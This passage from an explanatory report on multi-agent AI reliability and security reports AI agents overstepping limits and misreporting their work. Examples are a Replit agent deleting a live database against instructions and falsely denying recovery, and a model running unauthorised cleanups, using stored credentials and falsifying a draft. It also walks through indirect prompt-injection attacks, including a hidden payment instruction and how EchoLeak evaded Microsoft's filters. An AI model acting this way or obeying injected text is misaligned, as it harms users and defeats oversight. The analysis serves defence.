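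The team in this comparison had a larger token budget than the single agent. Anthropic reports that its agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The company attributes the gain mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. But a single agent can't always use the extra tokens well, because its context fills up. Parallel work also cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions.

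Anthropic had to work to get its agents to delegate well. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When given only a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic considered the approach a poor fit for tasks in which agents must share the same context or depend heavily on each other, including most programming.

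Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why dividing a task can lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that pass between the agents of a team. If the team writes its messages from C alone, they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

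where I measures how much one quantity tells you about the other. An agent with C could write the same messages itself and then decide from them, so its best possible decision is at least as good. This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. It also assumes that the team reads nothing extra, so it doesn't apply to subagents that open pages the single agent would never reach.

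Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, using four models, no tools and the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 1,000 tokens the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent, and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.8. At 10,000 tokens the single agent scored 42.6 per cent, and three of the teams came within a point of it. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the text with random words, a team that worked in sequence did better than the single agent, perhaps because splitting the question into steps helped it filter out the noise. Dividing the work may therefore help agents with cluttered contexts, even though it would hinder an agent with a clean one.

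### Five architectures on six benchmarks

A separate group at Google ran a much broader comparison, in which the agents had tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations. These comprised nine models in five architectures on four benchmarks, and eight of the models in the same architectures on two more. The five architectures were:

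- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joined together, without a vote or any checking
- a decentralised team, whose members debated
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator directed three subagents
- a hybrid, in which the subagents of an orchestrator could also message each other.

The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same throughout. They also matched the reasoning budget at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so a single agent could take more turns than each member of a team.

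| Task | Success of one agent | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

All changes here are relative to a single agent. In financial analysis, success rose from 0.349 to 0.631, or 28 points, when an orchestrator coordinated the agents. In sequential planning, where agents craft objects in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Debate between agents produced modest gains in web research (9.2 per cent) and office tasks (5.6 per cent). The average change over all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent, which obscures the large differences between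 tasks.

The logs help to explain the extremes. For a financial question, one subagent could study news and regulation, another could study company filings, and a third could study the effect on operations, each without waiting for the others. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. When a team did the same task, only the third agent did anything necessary. The first was assigned to research the recipe and the second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

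*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives invented examples of both kinds. In the first, one agent needs 24 minutes to do three independent eight-minute reviews of a supplier, while three agents and a coordinator that needs two minutes finish in ten. In the second, three agents handle successive steps of a software repair. Each handover takes tokens to write and more to reconstruct what the previous agent knew, so a job that takes one agent 300 tokens takes the team 390. The procurement agent's comparison of suppliers looks like the first example, while agreeing on a specification, ordering and then paying looks more like the second.

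Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks, because little is left to improve and coordination still adds overhead. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks. It is better for judging when extra agents won't help than when they will, since single agents scored below the threshold on both web research and command-line tasks, yet an orchestrator helped with neither.

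The exact threshold is uncertain. It is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and the one for the number of agents is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487). The other measures how much less extra agents help when a single agent already does well, and it loses significance (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after this check is the single agent's score. Its positive coefficient shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well.

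The full regression explains about 37 per cent of the variation in configurations it had not seen (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that used only model ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent. The full regression still picked the best architecture for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. The software and command-line benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so each score on them could be off by about 20 points either way.

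All the models date from 2025. The researchers checked their predictions on web research with the newest three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Their regression wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best with each of them. The best team still beat the single agent, by 48 to 45 per cent for GPT-5.2 and by 50 to 36 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, though picking the best of four teams after the fact overstates the benefit of teamwork. The models of late 2026 can do far more alone, which should leave fewer tasks where a team can help. They may also delegate better than the models that Anthropic found poor at it in 2025, which would make teams more useful.

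### Do teams multiply mistakes?

Kim and colleagues report two measures of error amplification that differ greatly in size. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over all benchmarks, for example, independent agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18.

The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures create. It was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These numbers don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed more than half the time.

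A developer may not learn much about decisions from the trace-level measure. By itself it did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's score did. One likely reason is that the researchers gave each architecture one value for all tasks, so the regression had only five values of the measure. It's also unclear what the measure captures. Independent agents had the highest value, yet they never communicated, and the researchers found no coordination failures among them when they counted error types.

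Banu proves a limit on a different quantity, the probability that the final result is wrong. Suppose that n agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and any error that survives spoils the whole. If the errors are independent and nobody checks the work, then

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p

so the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. With three agents and a 10 per cent error rate, the team fails 27.1 per cent of the time, or 2.71 times as often. A coordinator that catches a share d of the errors lowers the limit to n(1 − d). If it catches half of them, the three agents fail 14.3 per cent of the time.

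A trace-level score of 17.2 for a team of three measures extra work, while the theorem concerns the chance of failure, so the score does not break this limit. Banu describes 17.2 as a ratio of failure rates, which is how Kim and colleagues define their task-level measure, but warns against putting the number into the formula. The task-level ratio is 1.18, well below three.

The theorem can also make teams look worse than they are, because it compares three agents doing one part each with one agent that has a single 10 per cent chance of error. One agent doing all three parts with a 10 per cent risk in each would also fail 27.1 per cent of the time. Smaller parts may also be easier, and if splitting the task cut each agent's error rate to 3.5 per cent, the team would fail about 10 per cent of the time, the same as one agent with a 10 per cent risk on the whole task. Whether real teams behave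 like this also depends on how agents respond to each other's mistakes.

### What the extra agents cost

Agents in a team put much of their effort into coordinating with each other. In the Google study, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task. Independent agents took 58 per cent more in total, debating agents 263 per cent more, a team with an orchestrator 285 per cent more, and the hybrid team 515 per cent more. Kim and colleagues call these percentages message overhead, but the figures match the increase in turns. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents, roughly tripling when a team went from five agents to ten.

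By the paper's estimate, a single agent got 3.1 times as many successes per token as a team with an orchestrator, and five times as many as the hybrid team. Only the ratios are usable, because the figure given for a single agent, 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens, is impossible when one attempt takes thousands of tokens. The ratios suggest that the matched budgets covered the agents' reasoning but not all their messages. If so, the teams had more computation than the single agents and still did no better on average.

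A vote is worth paying for if it saves more in errors than the extra agents cost. Suppose the manufacturer pays €0.10 each time an agent handles an order and loses €12.40 on each wrong decision, the 2 per cent overpayment on €620. A vote among five agents then costs an extra €0.40 per order. If their errors are independent, the vote raises accuracy from 70 to 83.7 per cent and saves about €1.70 per order. If half the orders are easy and half are hard, as in the earlier example, it saves less than €0.04 per order, which doesn't cover its cost. The manufacturer can find out which case applies by running the five agents on a few hundred past orders whose right answers it knows, and counting the decisions that the vote corrects and those it makes wrong.

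## How errors spread when nobody is attacking

Voting works on a single question that several agents answer separately. Most of a purchase is instead a chain of steps, each of which uses what the previous one produced. The arithmetic is the same as for a team whose members each do one part. If each of n steps is right with probability p, with independent errors and no checks, then

probability that the whole chain is right = pⁿ

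An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step completes 20 steps without an error 81.8 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 35.8 per cent. To complete 95 per cent of 20-step chains without an error, the agent would have to be right 99.74 per cent of the time at each step.

Suppose a step is right with probability p, and a check after it catches and corrects a share d of the errors. The step then ends up right with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). A check that catches 80 per cent of errors raises a step's reliability from 95 to 99 per cent, so the 20-step chain is right 81.8 per cent of the time instead of 35.8. If the steps were already 99 per cent reliable, the same check raises the chain's reliability from 81.8 to 96.1 per cent. But the check must rarely spoil correct work. If it also spoils 1 per cent of the correct steps, the chain with 95 per cent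 steps is right only 67.4 per cent of the time.

A single check at the end helps less. If each of 20 steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the final check catches 80 per cent of bad results, about 36 purchases in 100 are right, the check stops 51, and 13 go through wrong. Someone then has to find out which of the 20 steps caused the error in each of the 51 stopped purchases.

Real chains can do better than this, because some slips don't matter and others produce an error message that the agent can act on. They can also do worse if the checker makes the same errors as the agent, so it is better to check against records from outside the chain.

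### What goes wrong between steps

An agent can pass on a guess that the next agent treats as a fact. Suppose a subagent finds no delivery date on a supplier's page and reports "probably about a week". The orchestrator shortens this to "delivery in a week", and the maintenance manager is then promised the bearings within a week. Each agent acted reasonably on the text it had, but the orchestrator's summary left out the doubt. In the welding experiment, the software rejected o4-mini's invented sensor readings only because the tool took no arguments. A tool that accepted readings would have classified the invented numbers and returned a result that looked normal.

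Handovers can lose facts as well as doubts. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team in which one agent handled a phone application and a supervisor gave it instructions. The phone agent had the information that the username had to be a phone number. It didn't pass this on, the supervisor didn't ask, and the team kept failing to log in.

Repeated attempts can overload the system. If an orchestrator, its subagent and the software that makes the calls each try a failing request three times, the server receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If the server is failing because it's already overloaded, the retries prolong the fault. Replanning can create even more work. An orchestrator that starts with one task and splits every unfinished task into three smaller ones can have 243 tasks after five rounds.

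Cemri and colleagues studied how common such failures are. They read 150 logs from teams of agents, listed 14 types of failure, and refined the list until annotators working separately mostly agreed on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 logs from seven software frameworks.

| Failure | Group | Share of failures |
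|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | System design | 15.7% |
| Acting against its own stated reasoning | Between agents | 13.2% |
| Not recognising when to stop | System design | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | System design | 11.8% |
| Checking work incorrectly | Verification | 9.1% |
| Checking work partly or not at all | Verification | 8.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | Between agents | 7.4% |
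| Failing to ask for clarification | Between agents | 6.8% |
| Stopping too early | Verification | 6.2% |
| Five other failures | Mixed | 9.2% |

System design accounts for 44.2 per cent of the failures, problems between agents for 32.3 per cent and verification for 23.5 per cent. Repeating steps and not knowing when to stop make up more than a quarter of the failures, so wasted effort is more common in these logs than agents misleading each other. Withholding information, the phone agent's failure, accounts for less than 1 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because annotators can spot a repeated step in a log more easily than a missing message.

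Some checks tested the wrong thing. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the roles in a software company, produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled. Nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it had faults when it ran.

The researchers also tried to repair ChatDev, which had succeeded on 25.0 per cent of a set of programming tasks. Its success rate rose to 34.4 per cent with clearer instructions about each agent's role, and to 40.6 per cent with a workflow that sent work back until a senior agent approved it. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the larger gain may come from only five more successes. Better organisation seems to have helped, but ChatDev still failed on most of the tasks.

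The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may repeat themselves less. The taxonomy also doesn't show that a single agent would have avoided the failures. In Google's comparison of architectures, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### Agents that yield to a majority

An orchestrator often has to decide between conflicting reports. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (April 2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues tested how well one agent keeps to a right answer when its peers give wrong ones. The deciding agent read a question and the answers and reasoning of five peers, in random order, then gave the final answer. The researchers secretly told between zero and five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly.

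The questions came from three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question; BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes; and MetaTool, in which a model decides whether it needs a tool and which one to use. In the main experiment, all six agents ran the same model. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several small open ones.

With five honest peers, the deciding agent usually did about as well as alone, or slightly better. Most models also withstood one or two wrong peers, but accuracy collapsed once three of the five were wrong. With all five wrong, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, fell below 10 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest model, got worse from the first wrong peer onward. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was similarly vulnerable.

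The length of the argument mattered as well as the number of peers. A single wrong peer did more damage when it wrote several paragraphs than one sentence. Larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones when they were wrong. In several tasks, a Qwen model lost more accuracy to wrong peers running Qwen2.5 14B than to wrong peers running GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is more capable. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily persuaded by arguments in its own family's style. If so, a company that runs its orchestrator and every subagent on one model makes the orchestrator easier to mislead.

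Ko and colleagues compare the results to human conformity, but following the majority can also be sensible. An agent that has no information about its peers should give weight to an answer that three of them share. If that answer is wrong, and two other peers and the agent itself favour the right one, the count is three against three, so even fair weighing would lose some accuracy. The agent's mistake is treating the three as independent. An orchestrator can't tell from its subagents' conclusions alone whether they share a source, so it would have to see which pages they read.

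The experiment also used peers that were trying to mislead. Honest agents make the same mistakes as each other, but they may argue for them less persuasively. In the honest debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones. So the threshold of three is better evidence of what a wrong majority can do than of how often one will form by accident.

### Tools that fail without an alarm

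A search that finds no cheaper supplier and a search that fails can both return an empty list. MCP's error flag is meant to mark the failure, but the server's developer has to set it. Without the flag, the agent can't tell whether there are no cheaper suppliers or the search failed. When the flag is set, the agent still has to report the failure to whoever relies on its answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of that last step. A model receives a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, it failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, the smaller model in the new family. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the older models, failed nearly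 three times as often as its successor.

These are large improvements, but a tenfold drop could be from 50 per cent to 5 or from 1 per cent to 0.1, and a company would need much more checking in the first case. OpenAI also ran the test without the standing instructions that its own products use to discourage such behavior. The results therefore describe the model alone, which is closer to what a developer gets when building an agent from scratch.

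A related test on programming tasks counts how often a model falsely says that it has completed an action, has access to a tool, has verified something or is still working. GPT-5.6 Sol made these false claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such claims, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

The next release partly reversed the progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. On most other alignment tests, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) sees even the unchanged scores as a sign of falling behind,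 because he expects alignment to get harder and the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

An omission like this can turn a small fault into a bad decision. Suppose the file with one supplier's prices is missing, and the procurement agent compares the other two and recommends Harrow. The recommendation may be right, but the manager approves it assuming that the agent compared three suppliers, as the company's rules require, and has no reason to look for the missing prices. The harness could prevent this by attaching a list of failed calls to every final answer, whether or not the model mentions them. The list would still miss any failure that the tool reported as a success.

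### Small faults in a tightly coupled system

Government security agencies have described how these mechanisms could combine. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, is joint guidance with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its scenario for "structural risk" involves agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out actions, with little validation between them. The chain runs as follows:

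1. A small flaw in the orchestration makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks.
2. The extra tool calls and messages strain the system's resources.
3. Parts of the system begin to fail, and agents produce made-up outputs.
4. Agents further along accept those outputs as true.
5. In this degraded state, an agent selects a third-party tool that is malicious or badly configured.
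6. The tool returns harmful instructions, which compromise another agent. Wrong information spreads, and sensitive data is exposed.

The first four steps need no attacker. There is some evidence for each, since agents do repeat steps, report on work they haven't done and accept their peers' wrong conclusions. The Australian Signals Directorate presents the whole chain as an example and doesn't cite an incident in which it happened. The link between the fourth and fifth steps is also weaker than the others, because an agent can choose a bad tool when everything else is working.

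A company could break the chain in several places. It could limit replanning at the first step and spending at the second. At the third, the software could mark a failed subtask as failed and reject any substitute answer. None of these measures requires a better model. The agencies go further and recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most payments.

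The scenario closely matches an older theory of industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one part quickly affects the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear power station, will eventually have an accident in which several small failures interact, however carefully people run it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

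His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Another instrument led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. An agent that receives "success" from a payments server is in a similar position if the message means only that the server accepted the request.

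Perrow's account fits agents in other ways. Because an agent's tools share one context, a new tool can interact with old ones in ways its developer never considered. Safety measures can also add interactions. For instance, a checking agent that rejects too many drafts can set off the replanning that begins the agencies' scenario. Perrow also saw a dilemma in running such systems, because tight coupling calls for central control and fixed procedures, while complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise. Companies face the same choice when they decide how much freedom to give a subagent.

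Agents differ from reactors in how they are coupled. A reactor goes on producing heat after the operators shut it down, but a purchase of bearings can usually wait an hour. Most agents are tightly coupled only because someone connected them that way, and a developer can loosen the coupling with a queue, a delay or a person who approves payments. Software also keeps logs and copies, so a company can often examine a failure and restore the earlier state. Agents are harder to manage than reactors in one respect, because a language model that lacks the facts it needs can still write a fluent report, whereas a broken pump usually stops pumping.

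Some of Perrow's critics doubt that even industrial accidents are as inevitable as he claimed. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, pointed out that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. He thought ordinary management could have prevented the accident. Perrow put accidents in a separate category when one component fails and the damage follows in an expected way. The best-known accidents involving agents belong in that category.

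### When an agent destroys data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming company. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. By his public account, the agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

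The agent acted against a clear instruction and made a false statement about recovery that could have led Lemkin to give up on his data. When he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The empty results may still have contributed, since an agent that sees them may assume the database has no data to lose.

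Apart from both errors, a safeguard was missing. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the agent's context and did not change the agent's access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. With the databases separated, the same model could have made the same mistake and destroyed only test data.

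According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, says the model ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one) that the user hadn't named. The card also says the model used stored credentials without the user's authorisation and edited a research draft to state falsely that an equation had been computed and verified.

The model chose the wrong targets, but it could delete them only because its permissions allowed it. If its access had covered only the machines in the request, the cleanup would have failed with an error message. Credentials left within the agent's reach are a similar weakness, because they give it access that nobody meant to grant. Tighter permissions and reversible actions limit such damage whatever caused the model's mistake.

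OpenAI has measured how often its models cause harm of this kind in simulated offices with email, project management and sales software. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Harm | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
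|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Without the policy, the newer model did much better than the older one, and the policy helped the older model most. Even with the policy, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 per cent of cases. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so a real purchasing department should see a lower rate, but relying on the model's judgment alone for payments would be unwise.

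The policy didn't reduce service disruption for either model, though the rates are too low to show that it increased it. The policy may not help because the model has to apply it, and a model that doesn't recognise that restarting a server will cut off its users has no reason to ask first.

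## Instructions hidden in the content an agent reads

A policy that tells an agent when to ask for approval is only text in the agent's context. Anyone who can get text into that context can try to override the policy. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The attacker never messages the agent directly and needs no login to the company's systems.

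### From a supplier's web page to a payment

A fraudster could put instructions for agents on a website for a bearing supplier that doesn't exist, advertise low prices and quick delivery, and get the site to rank well in search results. Attackers don't always need their own site, though. Manic (2026) points out in *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents* that user comments on an honest site can also carry instructions, so a review under a real supplier's product might also work.

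The fraudster's page looks ordinary to a person, but its code contains a paragraph that the browser never shows, because the fraudster has placed it off the edge of the screen or in the metadata that describes the page to other software. This time the procurement agent reads supplier pages itself instead of sending subagents. Its web tool returns the page's text, including the hidden paragraph, and the harness adds it all to the context. So far every program has worked as its developers intended.

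The hidden paragraph resembles the notes real suppliers publish for customers. It states that new buyers must pay a refundable deposit of €480 before getting a quotation. The model has learned to follow instructions and finish tasks, and paying the deposit looks like the next step in this task. It may refuse because nobody at the company mentioned a deposit, but models differ greatly in how often they refuse.

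If the model follows the instruction, it writes a call to the payments tool with the fraudster's account number. The payments server receives a correctly formed request from an agent that has permission to pay. The company requires confirmation only above €500, so the money leaves without anyone seeing the request. The fraudster had no access to the payments tool, and the web tool that let the instruction in could not make payments, but the agent could use both. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, which is a trusted program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

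An attacker could also use the same page to steal information. They might write the hidden paragraph to tell buyers to state their current supplier's price when requesting a quotation. The agent has Harrow's price of €3.10 in its context and could reveal it in a single email. The company might never find out, because the email would look like any other request. The instruction is hard to recognise as hostile because good human buyers sometimes reveal a competing price to get a better one.

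### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He counts any text or image that an attacker could control as untrusted. If an agent reads strangers' web pages and the company's contracts but can't send anything out, an attacker may still mislead it but can't make it leak the contracts. If the agent reads no web pages or other outside text, an attacker has no way to give it instructions.

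A company that reviews its tools one at a time can therefore approve every one and still end up with a dangerous agent. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. The maker of a finished product can test and fix the combination of tools it sells, but nobody has tested the combination a particular user assembles.

A simple count shows how quickly combinations grow. Let a be the number of untrusted sources an agent reads, b the number of private stores it can read, and c the number of exits through which it can send data. Each theft enters through one source, takes data from one store and leaves through one exit, so

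number of theft paths ≤ a × b × c

The procurement agent has three untrusted sources: supplier web pages, incoming email and quotations from suppliers' agents. It has two private stores, the contracts and the email archive. Its three exits are outgoing email, messages to suppliers' agents and the addresses of the web pages it requests. Combining one source, one store and one exit gives up to 18 paths.

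| Change to the agent | Sources | Stores | Exits | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Add a calculator | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Add an archive of engineering drawings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Add a file-sharing service | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Disconnect email | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The file-sharing service adds 30 paths because it plays all three roles. Outsiders can put files in it, the company keeps private files there, and the agent can share a file with anyone. A tool like this raises the count from abc to (a + 1)(b + 1)(c + 1). Email also plays all three roles, so 14 of the original 18 paths depend on it.

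A single connection can be enough for an attacker to steal private data. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which let an agent read public issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can file), access private code repositories, and publish proposed changes. In May 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use a public issue to make an agent copy private material into a publicly visible proposed change.

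The count is an upper limit, because the host may block some combinations, for example by refusing to open web addresses the agent has composed itself. It also weights all paths equally, although a path from a stranger's web page to the contracts matters more than one from a long-standing supplier to last year's newsletters. Finally, the count is accurate only if every exit is listed. The reference line on a payment can also carry data out, because whoever receives the money can read it. Counting it as a fourth exit raises the number of paths from 18 to 24.

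The largest omission is harm that doesn't involve stealing data. The €480 deposit needed an untrusted source and a payments tool, but no private data, so an agent could lack one part of the trifecta and still be unsafe to connect to a bank account. If d is the number of damaging actions an agent can take, there are up to a × d more routes to harm. With three untrusted sources and two damaging actions, such as making a payment and cancelling an order, that is up to six more. Some attacks don't need the agent to take an action. If a page persuades it to recommend the wrong supplier, the harm is done once the manager believes the recommendation.

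### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A careless program builds a command by pasting in whatever a user typed. That works for the first of these suppliers and fails for the second:

```sql
SELECT price FROM contracts WHERE supplier = 'Harrow'
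SELECT price FROM contracts WHERE supplier = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and parses the remaining letters as part of the command. This causes only an error message, but an attacker who chooses the text carefully can make the database run their own command.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately:

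```sql
SELECT price FROM contracts WHERE supplier = ?
```

The database parses the command before it reads the name, so it only compares the name with those on file, whatever the name contains. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so repeated attempts are no more likely to succeed.

A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of text, with no separate place for data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a request for approval in a CV, the model may treat it as an instruction. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give it less authority, or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make the model less likely to follow the hidden request, but they don't rule it out in the way a parameterised query rules out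 SQL injection.

Another difference is that a database can find a supplier's contract without understanding the supplier's name, while an agent has to understand the supplier's page, because the page is supposed to affect what it buys, from whom and at what price. Part of the SQL remedy still works when the agent needs very little from the page. If ordinary software extracts the price and passes on only a number, that number may be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction. A delivery condition or an answer to a technical question is harder to reduce in this way.

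David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk should consider not using a language model for the job. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says the problem needs ongoing work rather than a one-time fix. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent, even though it had a good remedy. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults.

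### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack route.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search brings the email into the context along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead Copilot to put confidential details from the context into a web address and include that address in its answer. When the employee's application displays the answer, it automatically contacts the address, and the attacker's server records the request and the data it contains. The employee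 doesn't have to click anything, but the attack works only once the employee asks a suitable question.

Microsoft had put three safeguards along this route, and the attack got past each one:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The email read like a request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The attackers also used an image instead of a link, because applications load images without a click.
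- The application would load images only from approved domains. A preview service for Microsoft Teams was on the approved list, and it would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked.

Gruss, of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so large. Unpredictability explains only the first failure. The other two were gaps in conventional software, which engineers could find and close without changing the model.

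EchoLeak was a demonstration. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. It also notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from an AI product in use. Their claim is doubtful because no customer is known to have lost data and because Willison lists fourteen earlier cases in released products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023.

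*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was discovered in February 2024 and also began with an email. Copilot fetched private data and put it into a link as invisible characters, and the theft succeeded if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had a version that needed no click. Willison observes that vendors usually respond by closing the exit the data left through. In the count of theft paths, this small repair removes a × b paths at once, but the injected instructions still reach the model, so the next researcher only has to find another exit.

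ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration from 2025, sent data out by a route that the victim's company could not easily monitor. Researchers hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected Gmail to Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. The agent looked up sensitive messages and then visited a web address that included their contents. The request came from the service's own machines, so it would not necessarily have appeared in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. The researchers reported the flaw in June, and the fix came in early August.

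### Fake error reports for coding agents

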